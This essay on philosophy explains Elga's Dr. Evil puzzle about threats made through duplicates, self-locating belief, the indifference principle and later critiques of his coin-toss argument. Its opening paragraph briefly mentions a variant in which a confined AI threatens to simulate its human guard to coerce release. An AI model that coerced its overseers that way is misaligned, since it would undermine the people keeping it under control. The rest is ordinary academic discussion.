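# Coercion through duplicates and simulated copies of the person threatened

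## Dr. Evil's letter and the question of who one is

Coercion through duplicates is a kind of threat that philosophers use to study what a person may believe about himself. The threatener makes an exact copy of the victim, tells the victim about it, and threatens to torture the copy unless the copy gives in. The threatener doesn't need physical access to the victim. The copy seems to remember the victim's whole life and believes it is him, so the victim may wonder how he knows that he is not the copy. This doubt puts pressure on him. The copy can be a living body or a computer simulation, and in one later version a confined AI threatens to simulate the person guarding it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a threat should move a rational person at all.

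The standard version comes from Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) sends him a letter that opens with "Dear Sir" and an apology for leaving out his name. The PDF writes that it has just created a duplicate of Dr. Evil, whom it calls Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation inside its "skepticism lab". At each moment Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same letter now. If within ten minutes Dup does what would amount to deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Elga stipulates that Dr. Evil knows the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

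The PDF wants Dr. Evil, the man on the moon, to surrender, but its letter threatens to torture only Dup. Nobody will harm Dr. Evil if he launches his bomb. Dup's surrender would be of no use to the PDF, since he sits in a replica and has no bomb to launch. The puzzle is how a threat to torture Dup could give Dr. Evil a reason to surrender.

Elga describes two ways Dr. Evil could reason about the letter. In one, Dr. Evil notes that he and Dup are in the same subjective state and concludes that he should be unsure which of the two he is. If he is Dup and doesn't surrender, the PDF will torture him. He decides that his plans for the Earth are not worth that risk, so he surrenders.

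The defiant way of thinking starts before any letter arrives, when Dr. Evil is sure of who he is and sure that nobody can get into his base. The PDF can make duplicates of him, but he does not care what happens to them. According to this reasoning, he ought to remain certain that he is Dr. Evil even if the PDF makes a duplicate. The duplicate ought to be certain that he is Dr. Evil too. He will be wrong, but no worse off than the other deluded inhabitants of the skepticism lab.

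These two villains both believe the PDF, and they are equally selfish, since neither would give up anything for Dup's sake. They disagree about whether Dr. Evil, once he has read the letter, may stay certain that he is Dr. Evil. If he may, he can treat the torture as a threat only to someone else; otherwise, he bears some of the risk himself. Elga holds that only the reasoning that ends in surrender is correct.

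The defiant villain's rule of staying certain looks odd, because two men with identical experiences both follow it and one of them becomes certain of something false. This alone doesn't refute the rule, since sensible rules of belief often mislead unlucky people, and a brain in a vat that trusts its senses may be doing nothing unreasonable. But the defiant villain still has to explain why the rule is sensible here, when he knows it is misleading one of the two people using it.

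### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

In the theory of belief, a person's *subjective state* is everything he experiences and seems to remember at a moment. Two people, one looking at a painting and the other at a perfect print of it, might have the same visual experience. Their subjective states still differ if one remembers buying a museum ticket and the other remembers hanging the print in his kitchen. Dr. Evil and Dup have the same experiences and the same apparent memories. Each seems to remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, though only Dr. Evil did.

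A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Elga's example is someone who does not know whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won baseball's 1955 World Series but leans towards the Yankees. They might have a credence of 0.6 in the Yankees and 0.4 in the Dodgers. The Dodgers won, but that does not make these credences unreasonable. Dr. Evil likewise has to decide how much credence to give to being Dr. Evil and how much to being Dup, not just whether to be sure.

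A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, whereas a belief about baseball is about what the world is like. The philosopher John Perry gives the classic everyday example in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he had lacked the belief he would have put as "I am making a mess". When he acquired it, he stopped walking and straightened the sack.

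Perry shows that no description can replace the word "I". Suppose he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess. That would explain why he looked in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry, so the explanation still needs "I". The same holds for "now". A professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, sits still in his office as noon arrives, and then gets up. He gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now, though he has learned nothing new about the schedule.

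The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses the image of a person who has a complete map of the world but doesn't know where to put the "you are here" arrow. It also retells an extreme case from the philosopher David Lewis, in which two gods inhabit the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know every fact about the world, but neither knows which of the two gods he is.

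Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that self-locating beliefs play any part in explaining action. When a man and his friend both notice that the man's trousers are on fire, the man drops to the ground and rolls while the friend does not. On their view, the two have the same beliefs and desires, but the man can make that body roll and his friend cannot. If they are right about action in general, Dr. Evil's doubt about who he is could never move him to surrender. But their explanation depends on a difference in ability between two people, and it is hard to see how it would help with Perry in the supermarket, who could have straightened the sack at any point on his walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reports their objection, also raises the possibility that human beings cannot act intentionally without self-locating beliefs, even if some imaginable god could. Elga takes the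 category of self-locating beliefs for granted, as do most participants in the later debate.

Philosophers represent self-locating belief with *centered worlds*. A possible world is a complete way things could be. A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time marked as "me, now", formally a triple ⟨w, i, t⟩ of a world, an individual and a time. The professor's centered worlds at half past eleven and at noon differ only in t, while those of Dr. Evil and Dup, as they read their letters, differ only in i. Elga describes a centered world as a maximally specific predicament. A person who is unsure of his predicament divides his credence among centered worlds, as a person who is unsure what the world is like divides his among possible worlds.

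The closest example to Dr. Evil's situation is that of O'Leary, which Elga borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is spending the night in the locked trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening, so the two will feel exactly alike. When he wakes at 1:00, what time should he think it is?

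Elga answers that O'Leary ought to be uncertain whether it is 1:00 or 2:00, although he knows where he is, how often he wakes, at what hours, and what he forgets in between. Even a minute-by-minute history of the whole night would not help him, because it would include both awakenings without showing which one he is in now. Perry's shopper could end his ignorance by looking into his cart, but O'Leary would find the same things in the trunk at 1:00 as at 2:00.

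At 9:00, when O'Leary has just found himself in the trunk, he is confident that his present subjective state occurs only once in all of history, but at 1:00 he is confident that it occurs twice. He has lost a certainty even though the night has gone exactly as he expected. Elga treats Dr. Evil the same way. Before the letter, Dr. Evil is confident that only one person is ever in his present state. Afterwards he is confident that two people are, so he ought to doubt which of them he is.

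The two cases differ in how much the person could be wrong about. O'Leary is the same person at both hours, so if he guesses the time wrong, he is mistaken only about the hour, whereas Dup would be mistaken about his entire past if he believed what he seems to remember. Someone defending Dr. Evil's defiance could try to argue from this difference, and whether Dr. Evil may rely on his memories is one of the main points in dispute.

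What Dr. Evil should believe also cannot simply be computed by *conditionalization*, the standard rule for revising credences. Under this rule, on learning something, one becomes certain of it and rescales the rest of one's credences to fit. Whatever reaches certainty stays certain. This suits beliefs about unchanging facts, such as the atomic number of lead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it does not suit the professor, who at half past eleven is certain that it is not yet noon and later has to give up that certainty. Dr. Evil's certainty that he is Dr. Evil poses the same difficulty. If the letter should shake it, conditionalization can neither describe the change nor determine his new credence. Elga therefore uses a separate principle, on which predicaments like those of Dr. Evil and Dup deserve equal credence.

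### What the threat depends on

The PDF's plan rests on several conditions, and it fails if any one of them does.

The copy must be unable to tell itself apart from the original. This is a condition on experience and apparent memory, so a difference in Dup's blood chemistry that he could not feel would not matter. A different smell in the replica base would defeat the plan if Dr. Evil knew which smell belonged to which base. The same condition explains why the letter opens rudely, without a name. The PDF needs a text that it can show to both men, and a name would either mislead one of them or reveal who he was. Since the match holds at each moment, Dr. Evil cannot find out which man he is by running a test. If he knocks on the wall to hear whether it sounds like the one on the moon, Dup knocks too and hears the same thing.

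The victim must also believe the message. Elga stipulates that the PDF is perfectly honest and that Dr. Evil knows it. In any realistic version, the victim would have to weigh the chance of a bluff as well as the chance of being the copy. Bluffing would be tempting, because a victim who believed in the duplicate would have the same reason to comply whether or not anyone had built one.

The threat also depends on the victim's concern for himself. A Dr. Evil who surrenders cares more about avoiding even a risk of torture than about destroying the Earth. A fanatic who would accept any amount of pain for his cause could agree that he might well be Dup and launch the bomb anyway.

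Finally, the threatener needs control over the copy. The PDF controls Dup's surroundings, can see what he does, and can hurt him. It needs no such power over Dr. Evil, which makes the method attractive against someone in an impregnable base.

The PDF's threat differs from an ordinary hostage threat, which works through concern for someone else. When kidnappers hold a man's daughter, he knows that he is the father and that she is the one in danger, and he pays because he loves her. If he did not care about her, he would have no reason to pay. Dr. Evil does not care what happens to any duplicates, so if Dup were only a hostage, Dr. Evil would have no reason to give in. But Dup can say just as sincerely, ten minutes before the PDF tortures him, that he does not care about duplicates, so saying it does not show the speaker that he is safe.

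The difference would show if the PDF truthfully told each reader which man he was. The selfish Dr. Evil would relax and go back to his bomb. The father would be as frightened as before, since he never doubted who was who. A villain who cared what happened to Dup would face both a hostage threat and a threat to himself, and learning that he was the original would remove only the threat to himself.

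### Belief, action and the invitation to threats

Elga points out that what Dr. Evil ought to do depends on what he ought to believe and on how his beliefs and values should guide his action. Most of Elga's paper is about belief, specifically whether Dr. Evil should doubt that he is Dr. Evil, and how strongly. Someone might grant the doubt but refuse to assign it a probability. Brian Weatherson (2005) takes roughly this position in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, and argues that ignorance about one's identity gives little guidance to someone making a decision.

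Even once it is settled how likely Dr. Evil is to be Dup, there is still the question of what he should do. Suppose he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil. Surrendering spares him torture if he is Dup, but if he is Dr. Evil, he gives up his plans and gains nothing. Elga moves from equal credence to surrender in a single sentence, relying on Dr. Evil's own judgement that his plans are not worth the risk. That step requires a view about how to compare the two outcomes and about what it means to choose when another man in the same state is choosing too.

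A villain who predictably surrenders to letters of this kind gives his enemies a reason to send them, however sound his reasoning is once a letter has arrived. He also has a reason to take precautions. Elga imagines that Dr. Evil had earlier filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a subjective state matching his own and facing torture if it ever surrendered. On reading the PDF's letter, he should then be confident that he is one of those brains, and so should not surrender. The PDF could have forestalled this with thousands of brains facing torture if they refused to surrender, and Dr. Evil could have replied with millions. Elga ends the paper by saying he is uncomfortable with the thought that the fate of the Earth should depend on this "brain race".

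## The indifference principle and the coin-toss argument for it

Elga is uncomfortable with the brain race, but he thinks the principle that leads to it is true. The principle, which he calls INDIFFERENCE, is that "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." It fixes how confident Dr. Evil should be that he is Dup once he has read the letter. The indifference is only about likelihood, so someone can care enormously whether he is the one facing torture and still think the two possibilities equally likely.

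Two centered worlds are "similar" if they share the same possible world, so that they differ at most in which person or time is marked "me, now", and if the marked people are in indistinguishable subjective states at the marked times. Being Dr. Evil with the letter in his hand and being Dup with the letter in his hand meet both conditions, so each deserves a credence of one half. The same goes for O'Leary's awakenings at 1:00 and 2:00. If the PDF had made nine duplicates, the reader of the letter should give each of the ten candidates a credence of one tenth, and so be 90% confident that he is a duplicate. Dr. Evil and the PDF would compete over the number of duplicates because this confidence depends on it.

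Similar centered worlds can also differ in both person and time. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, imagine that the PDF is scanning Dr. Evil's base now and will build the replica next week, and that nothing can stop it. When told this, Dr. Evil should start to wonder whether he has the date wrong. The threat can work even if the duplicate does not exist yet, as long as the victim is sure that it will.

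### Why the two people must share a world

Elga distinguishes his principle from a much stronger claim, which he rejects as absurd. The stronger claim is that two centered worlds deserve equal credence whenever the marked people are in indistinguishable states, even if those people are in different possible worlds. Elga compares the actual world, centered on the reader, with another possible world centered on a brain in a vat that has exactly the reader's experiences. The stronger claim would require the reader to think it as likely as not that he is the brain. But nobody should become so unsure of everything merely because someone can describe such a brain.

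The indifference principle has no such consequence, because possible worlds can differ greatly in how plausible they are. The hypothesis that the world contains only one deluded brain is an implausible rival theory of what exists. Dr. Evil and Dup, by contrast, both exist in the same world, and every fact about the moon base and the skepticism lab is the same whichever of them is now reading the letter.

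Being a brain in a vat can still be a serious possibility for someone if such brains exist in the same world. Elga retells a story from the philosopher Hartry Field in which a maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats" is feeding them their experiences. If he is confident that some of these brains are in exactly his state, the principle requires him to take seriously the possibility that he is one of them. If there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is one.

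Elga concludes that there are two kinds of sceptical worry. The thought that nothing exists except one deluded brain conflicts with most of what a person believes about the world, and he may reasonably give it very little credence even though he cannot rule it out. The maintenance man already believes in the vats, the brains and the program, and is unsure only of where he is among them, so his worry conflicts with none of his beliefs about the world. Elga sees no default bias that would let the man dismiss it.

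The principle also does not determine how to divide credence between worlds. Suppose that Dr. Evil, after reading the letter, is 70% confident that the PDF has really built a duplicate. The principle splits that 70% into 35% for being Dr. Evil in a world with a duplicate and 35% for being Dup, but it cannot be used to decide whether 70% was right.

This gap matters in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which philosophers have debated at length. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Elga answers one third. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) recounts that in Elga's argument, the indifference principle shows only that the two awakenings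 after tails deserve equal credence. Elga needs a separate step to show that waking on Monday after heads deserves the same credence as waking on Monday after tails. Someone could accept the principle, reject that step and answer one half.

### Al, his duplicate and a biased coin

Elga argues for the principle using a case called DUPLICATION, which is about a man called Al rather than Dr. Evil. Al faces no threat and has no decision to make. While he sleeps, researchers make a duplicate of him and put it in a duplicate environment. The next morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the whole plan in advance, and Elga assumes for simplicity that when he wakes he is unsure only whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga wants to show that his credence in each possibility should be one half.

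The original story offers no obvious way to derive a credence, so Elga adds a coin toss. In TOSS&DUPLICATION, the researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They duplicate Al however it lands, and both he and the duplicate wake as before. Since the toss doesn't affect the duplication, it shouldn't change Al's confidence that he is Al. But it adds a chance that everyone agrees on, which Elga can use to work out the disputed credence.

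When Al wakes, he could be in any of four predicaments. Write HA for heads and being Al, HD for heads and being the duplicate, and TA and TD for the same two predicaments after tails. P stands for the credences that Al ought to have when he wakes, and P(X | Y) for his credence in X on the supposition that Y is true. Elga has three premises:

1. P(heads) = 10%.
2. The figure stays the same on the supposition that he is Al: P(heads | HA or TA) = 10%.
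3. It also stays the same on the supposition that one of the predicaments HA and TD is his: P(heads | HA or TD) = 10%.

Premise 1 holds because Al knew the coin's chance when he went to sleep and, according to Elga, has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss since. Premise 2 concerns what he should think if he found out that he was Al. The researchers duplicate Al in the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, so he should learn nothing about the coin from finding out who he is.

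Elga calls only premise 3 controversial. In it, he claims that Al's credence in heads should also stay at 10% if Al can say with certainty, "Either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate."

These premises imply equal credence. By the definition of conditional probability, premise 2 implies that P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = 10%, and premise 3 implies that P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)] = 10%. The two fractions have the same numerator and the same value, so their denominators are also the same, and P(TA) = P(TD). By premise 1, these two credences add up to 90%, so each is 45%.

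Substituting 45% into premise 2 gives P(HA) / [P(HA) + 45%] = 10%, so P(HA) = 5%. Since the probabilities of the two heads predicaments add up to 10%, P(HD) is also 5%.

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Adding up the columns gives a credence of 50% in being Al and 50% in being the duplicate. Because the coin was irrelevant to who he is, Al should have the same credences in DUPLICATION, where nobody tosses a coin.

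The proof is valid, and it works for any chance strictly between 0 and 1, not just 10%. Under premises 1 and 2 alone, Al could split each row in any proportion, as long as he split both rows the same way. Premise 3 is needed to make the split even.

### What Al should think if only one sleeper wakes

Elga defends premise 3 with another experiment, COMA. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. This is exactly the information that premise 3 concerns.

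Elga says Al should be 10% confident in heads when he wakes. Al went to sleep sure that the chance of heads was 10%, and he knew that somebody would wake up in exactly his current state however the coin landed. Since waking gives him no news about the toss, his credence should stay at 10%.

In COMA the waking man is Al exactly when the coin landed heads, so he must be as confident of being Al as he is of heads. On Elga's view, Al goes to bed certain of who he is but, if he wakes, should be 90% confident that he is a duplicate made overnight. Anyone who thinks his memory of being Al should count for something will object, and Elga replies by addressing when a person may trust his memory.

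COMA may also fail to support premise 3. The premise concerns TOSS&DUPLICATION, where both sleepers wake and Al merely supposes that the coin and his identity match up in a certain way, whereas in COMA one sleeper never wakes. Elga offers an intermediate case, DELAYED COMA, for readers who doubt that the two cases should agree. Both sleepers wake, as in TOSS&DUPLICATION. Five minutes later the researchers use the result of the toss to decide who may stay awake, choosing Al after heads and the duplicate after tails.

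A man in this experiment starts with all four predicaments open. If he is still awake after five minutes, he can rule out HD and TA, because the researchers would have put him into a coma in either of those. He has then learned what Al only supposes in premise 3. Elga next shortens the delay. The man's final credence in heads should be the same whether he waits five minutes, thirty seconds or not at all. With no wait, the experiment is COMA, so the credence that is right in COMA should also be right in premise 3.

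Elga's figures are consistent under this treatment. During the five minutes, a man with the credences in the table should think he has a 50% chance of going into a coma (45% from TA and 5% from HD). If he stays awake, only HA at 5% and TD at 45% remain, so his credence in heads should be 5/50, or 10%.

Two other critics attack COMA. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, denies that the credence Al should have in COMA carries over to TOSS&DUPLICATION, and Weatherson doubts that the man who wakes in COMA can assign heads a precise probability.

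### From Al to everybody else

Al's case is unusually simple because he is unsure only of the coin toss and his identity. Real people are unsure of much more. Elga addresses this in an appendix by considering Al's beliefs conditional on a supposition.

Suppose Al also wonders whether it rained overnight and thinks it 70% likely. In DUPLICATION he now has four predicaments to consider: being Al after rain, being the duplicate after rain, and the same two after a dry night. Elga picks any two that are similar, such as the two after rain, and supposes that Al is in one of them. On that supposition Al is again unsure only of who he is, so Elga can add the coin and run the whole argument under it. The argument shows that Al should give each of the two a conditional credence of one half. His unconditional credences in them must then also be equal, because each is one half multiplied by his credence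 that he is in one of the two. Al should therefore give 35% to each predicament after rain and 15% to each after a dry night. He may still think rain more likely than a dry night, because a rainy world and a dry world are different possible worlds.

The same method covers uncertainty about time. In O'Leary's case, one can imagine a coin toss that determines whether he wakes at 1:00 or at 2:00, and then reason as before. Elga concludes that the principle holds for similar centered worlds in general.

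Weatherson points out a gap here that doesn't involve duplicates. He imagines a scientist, Leslie, who is locked in the trunk of her car and wakes twice like O'Leary, but who also doesn't know the exact half-life of an element she has discovered. The half-life could be any of infinitely many values between one and two nanoseconds, and she gives each value a credence of zero. Every fully specific predicament includes one of these values, so she gives each predicament a credence of zero too. She then satisfies Elga's principle trivially, even if she is certain for no reason that this is her second awakening. Elga's method cannot help her because it would require dividing by zero.

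Weatherson repairs the principle by applying it to broader descriptions, such as "this is my first awakening" and "this is my second". These deserve equal credence if every world that contains either awakening contains exactly one of each, with indistinguishable experiences. He suspects that Elga should accept this version, and that seems right, because it would be odd if ignorance of some chemistry exempted O'Leary from the principle.

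### Getting out what one put in

The philosopher Feraz Azhar and the physicists Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo make a more serious objection in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2022). They accept premises 1 and 2, and they agree that what Al should believe in COMA settles premise 3, but they deny that Elga has shown what that is. In their view, the answer is 10% only for someone who already gives equal credence to being Al and being the duplicate, so the argument is circular.

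Their calculation starts by leaving open what Elga wants to prove. Let a be Al's credence, on waking in TOSS&DUPLICATION, that he is Al, and let h be the chance of heads. By premise 2 the coin and his identity are independent, so his credence in HA is h × a and his credence in TD is (1 − h) × (1 − a). Now he learns that one of these two is true. His new credence in heads is the share of HA in their sum:

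P(heads | HA or TD) = h × a / [h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)].

Azhar and colleagues write this as the old credence in heads multiplied by a factor F:

F = a / [h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)].

Premise 3 means that F equals 1, so the information changes nothing. The top and bottom of the fraction must then be equal. Subtracting h × a from both gives (1 − h) × a = (1 − h) × (1 − a). Since h is not 1, a must equal 1 − a, so a is one half.

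Suppose instead that Al wakes 90% sure that he is Al. With the same coin, he has these credences:

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9% | 1% |
| Tails | 81% | 9% |

This Al satisfies premises 1 and 2. His credence in heads is 10% overall, and also 10% (9 parts in 90) within the column for being Al. Now he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This leaves two of the four cells, each with 9%, so his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%, with F equal to 5. If he had started 99% sure of being Al, it would have risen to about 92%.

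These numbers are coherent. Al was confident that he was Al and that the likely result had come up, but he has learned that he cannot be right about both. Either he is Al and the unlikely result came up, or he is the duplicate and the likely result came up. He therefore compromises between the two opinions. If he is equally confident of being Al and of being the duplicate to begin with, his confidence in each result of the toss equals its chance.

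Azhar and colleagues also run the calculation backwards, from a credence in heads in COMA to the credence in being Al that would produce it. Elga mentions a view he credits to the philosopher James Pryor, that Al should wake in COMA with slightly more than 10% credence in heads because his memories still count slightly as evidence. If the figure were 12%, F would be 1.2, and Al would have to be about 55% sure of being Al in TOSS&DUPLICATION. If the figure were 50%, he would have to be 90% sure. Whatever credence in being Al a person starts with, reasoning through COMA leaves it unchanged. Azhar and colleagues also repeat Elga's proof line by line with F left open, in case their shorter version missed something, and get the same result.

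### Whether waking up is evidence about the coin

Elga can reply that he derives the 10% in COMA from a general rule about chance, which he takes from David Lewis, rather than by assuming equal credence. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2008) states the rule, known as the Principal Principle: one's credence in a proposition should equal what one expects its chance to be, provided one has no "inadmissible" information. A person who knows that a coin has a 10% chance of heads should be 10% confident of heads before looking. If he has glimpsed the coin lying heads up, he has inadmissible information and should ignore the chance. The dispute is then about whether waking up in COMA also provides inadmissible information.

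There is a good case that waking is not evidence about how the coin fell. The evening before, Al was certain that exactly one person would wake in the morning, and that this person would seem to remember being Al but wouldn't know whether he was Al. Al expected this whether the coin fell heads or tails, and whoever wakes finds things just as Al expected. An observation that was certain to follow either result cannot favour one over the other.

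This reasoning doesn't use the indifference principle. The principle doesn't apply to the two predicaments still open in COMA, because they belong to different worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails. So Elga can give someone a reason to accept premise 3 before they have any view about how to divide credence between duplicates.

Azhar and colleagues reply that Al's situation has changed overnight in two ways that matter. He is no longer certain that he is Al, and he has learned that his identity is now perfectly correlated with the toss. His evening list included only the fact that *somebody* would wake, but he also knew then that if *he* woke, the coin must have landed heads. In the morning he can't be sure that this applies to him, but if he is nearly sure that he is Al, he should be nearly sure that it does. Perry's shopper already knew that somebody was making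 a mess, and he still learned something when he found out it was him. A description of the morning without the word "I" may leave out the fact that bears on the coin.

Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that learning that two independent matters are linked can make one of them evidence about the other. They therefore call it invalid to argue that, because the coin has no causal connection with who Al is, learning how the two line up can't teach him anything about the coin. Suppose Al holds a lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning, and learns that either the coin landed heads and he won, or it landed tails and he lost. Although the coin had nothing to do with the lottery, his credence in heads should drop from 10% to about one in nine million.

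Jones and Müller conclude that the laws of probability alone do not imply the indifference principle. Elga must also rely on the intuition that being Al and being the duplicate are "on equal footing", whereas winning and losing a lottery are not, and this intuition somehow rests on the two people being identical copies. Jones and Müller remain agnostic about whether Elga's argument is convincing.

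The lottery doesn't settle the matter against Elga, because Al could not have been sure beforehand that the coin and the ticket would match up in that way. If he had held a losing ticket and the coin had landed heads, nobody could truthfully have told him that they matched. In COMA, the researchers arranged the experiment so that he could be sure beforehand that whoever woke would be able to say truly, "Either I am Al and it landed heads, or I am the duplicate and it landed tails." This difference supports Elga's feeling that waking up is no news.

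DELAYED COMA makes that feeling harder to keep. During the five minutes, the man who wakes 90% sure that he is Al should think it 82% likely that he is about to go into a coma. If he is still awake when the time is up, something unexpected has happened, and it would be strange to tell him that he has learned nothing bearing on the coin. He could have predicted that somebody would still be awake, but he was worried about whether he would be. Elga shrinks the delay to show that the delayed case should have the same answer as COMA, where 10% looks right. One can equally well start from the delayed case, where 10% looks right only if the man began 50% sure that he was Al, and extend the conclusion to COMA.

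Elga discussed the objection with Azhar and colleagues by email. He pointed out that the argument is not circular if one accepts premise 3 without a defense, provided that the premise is credible to someone with no prior commitment to the indifference principle. They agreed, but said that they do not find it credible in that way and that intelligent people may disagree about the appeal of an undefended premise.

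The charge of circularity seems slightly too strong. The algebra shows that, given premises 1 and 2, premise 3 is true exactly when Al's credence is one half. That makes premise 3 equivalent to the conclusion, but the rule about chance is a reason to believe it that doesn't come from the conclusion. Whether it is a good reason depends on what Al's evidence is when he wakes, which probability theory doesn't determine. Azhar and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Carroll and Sebens praised Elga for deriving equal credence from "seemingly innocuous principles" when others merely postulate it, but premise 3 is not innocuous enough to justify that praise.

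### The principle without the proof

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo find the indifference principle reasonable and mean to use a version of it in their own work on cosmology. They argue that Al has no reason to think himself more likely to be one of the two than the other, and that an even split is a sensible way to represent this. They add that he is "not compelled" to split his credence evenly and could start with a different credence without contradicting himself.

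Other arguments for equal credence also need a premise beyond the laws of probability. Sebens and Carroll start from the principle that a person's credence in being a particular one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of their surroundings. They strengthen this principle to cover cases like Dr. Evil's and derive equal credence from it. They admit the proof is so quick that it may make readers doubt the strengthened principle.

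Jones and Müller describe a rule of Müller's that can give a different answer from Elga's principle about what a person should expect to observe next. The rule treats his memory as a string of digits and favours the continuations that a computer fed with random input would be most likely to produce, which tend to extend the patterns already in the string. Two possible futures that are equally long and equally unrelated to his past get roughly equal probability, as they would on Elga's principle, but if one future fits his past much better than another, it gets more. Jones and Müller do not argue for this rule, but mention it to show that equal credence has serious competitors.

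Elga wants to show that a defiant Dr. Evil is making a mistake, so it matters whether equal credence is required or only reasonable. If Azhar and colleagues are right, a villain can read the letter and stay 90% sure that he is Dr. Evil without breaking any law of probability. The story of Al and the coin will not change his mind, because if he starts the argument with 90% credence, he will also finish with 90%. Azhar and colleagues still agree with Elga that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, assuming that he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Even a villain who is 90% sure of being the original faces a 10% risk that he is Dup, and if the torture is bad enough, that risk may be enough to make him surrender to the PDF.

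## Whether the original may trust his memory

A villain who reads the letter and stays 90% sure that he is Dr. Evil needs a reason, and the obvious one is that he remembers being Dr. Evil. People rely on memory for almost everything they believe about their own past, although they usually can't check it, and most people consider this reasonable. If Dr. Evil may do the same, he has reason to think that Dup, not he, faces torture.

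Elga first considers this objection in the case of O'Leary, who wakes at 1:00 with no memory of an earlier awakening. The objection is that if O'Leary should trust his memory, he should conclude that this is his first awakening. Elga agrees that people should trust their memories by default, but he thinks other beliefs can defeat that trust. Someone who doesn't remember being tickled in the last five minutes normally has good reason to think that nobody tickled him. But if he is sure that he would have forgotten any tickling by now, the missing memory gives him no reason to think so. O'Leary is in the same position, because he knows that at 2:00 he won't remember waking at 1:00.

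Dr. Evil is sure that two people have the memories he is now having and that one of them never lived through the events, so he can't tell from the memories which of the two he is. He is like a traveller who reads the time off a station clock and then hears that the station has two identical clocks, one of them an hour slow. The traveller may have looked at the good clock, but he can't rely on what he saw until he finds out which clock it was. The tickling example doesn't quite fit Dr. Evil, because his memories are vivid, not missing. Azhar and colleagues mention a person who is certain of the time until he learns that his watch is broken, but Dr. Evil has learned of no fault in his own memory, which works perfectly if he is Dr. Evil.

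Elga thinks Dr. Evil should still trust his memories in one respect. Dup's memories are copies of real ones, so whoever is reading the letter can still believe that Dr. Evil did the things he remembers, and should doubt only whether he himself is the one who did them. Elga compares a person who knows that he has received transplanted memories of someone else's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. This person should be confident that somebody once held such a bear, and that he himself never did. Elga gives the same answer to a referee who objected that if Dr. Evil remembers making the protective brains in his base, he can infer that he isn't one of them. The memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil made the brains, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil.

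This partial trust depends on an assumption that Elga puts in a footnote. Dr. Evil has to believe that people can copy memories but can't make them up from scratch. Otherwise his memories might not be a guide to anybody's past.

Trusting memory completely has strange results in COMA, where Al wakes if a coin with a 10% chance of heads lands heads, his duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. Elga imagines Al struggling to fall asleep because he fears the coma. If whoever wakes should trust his memory of being Al, he should announce with relief, "I made it!" Al can foresee the night before that this announcement will come however the coin lands. In a hundred such experiments, about ninety of the announcements would be wrong.

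Elga also rejects Pryor's compromise, on which Al's memories still count slightly. It is hard to see how they could. Evidence usually favours one hypothesis over another by being more likely if that hypothesis is true. Write m for the experience of seeming to remember Al's childhood. Then

P(Al | m) / P(duplicate | m) = [P(m | Al) / P(m | duplicate)] × [P(Al) / P(duplicate)].

The researchers made the duplicate so that he would seem to remember exactly what Al remembers. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, and m makes no difference. Azhar and colleagues think Al is free to choose the last ratio, his odds apart from the memory. A defender of the compromise could say that memory supports its content directly, without any such comparison. That is a respectable view of memory in ordinary life, but the defender would need to explain why the support remains when Al knows he would have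 the same memory either way.

### Evidence that only the original has

Elga assumes that Dr. Evil and Dup have the same evidence because everything seems the same to them. Externalists about evidence deny this, because they hold that a person's evidence can depend on how he is connected to the world, even if he can't detect the connection. Weatherson considers what follows if they are right.

His main example is Timothy Williamson's view that an experience gives someone evidence only if it gives her knowledge. On this view, a woman who knows she has hands has evidence that rules out her being a brain in a vat. A brain with the same experiences lacks this evidence, because its belief that it has hands is false. Similarly, if Dr. Evil knows he is on the moon, his evidence rules out his being Dup. He could then reasonably stay certain of who he is while Dup could not, and Elga's principle would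 be false.

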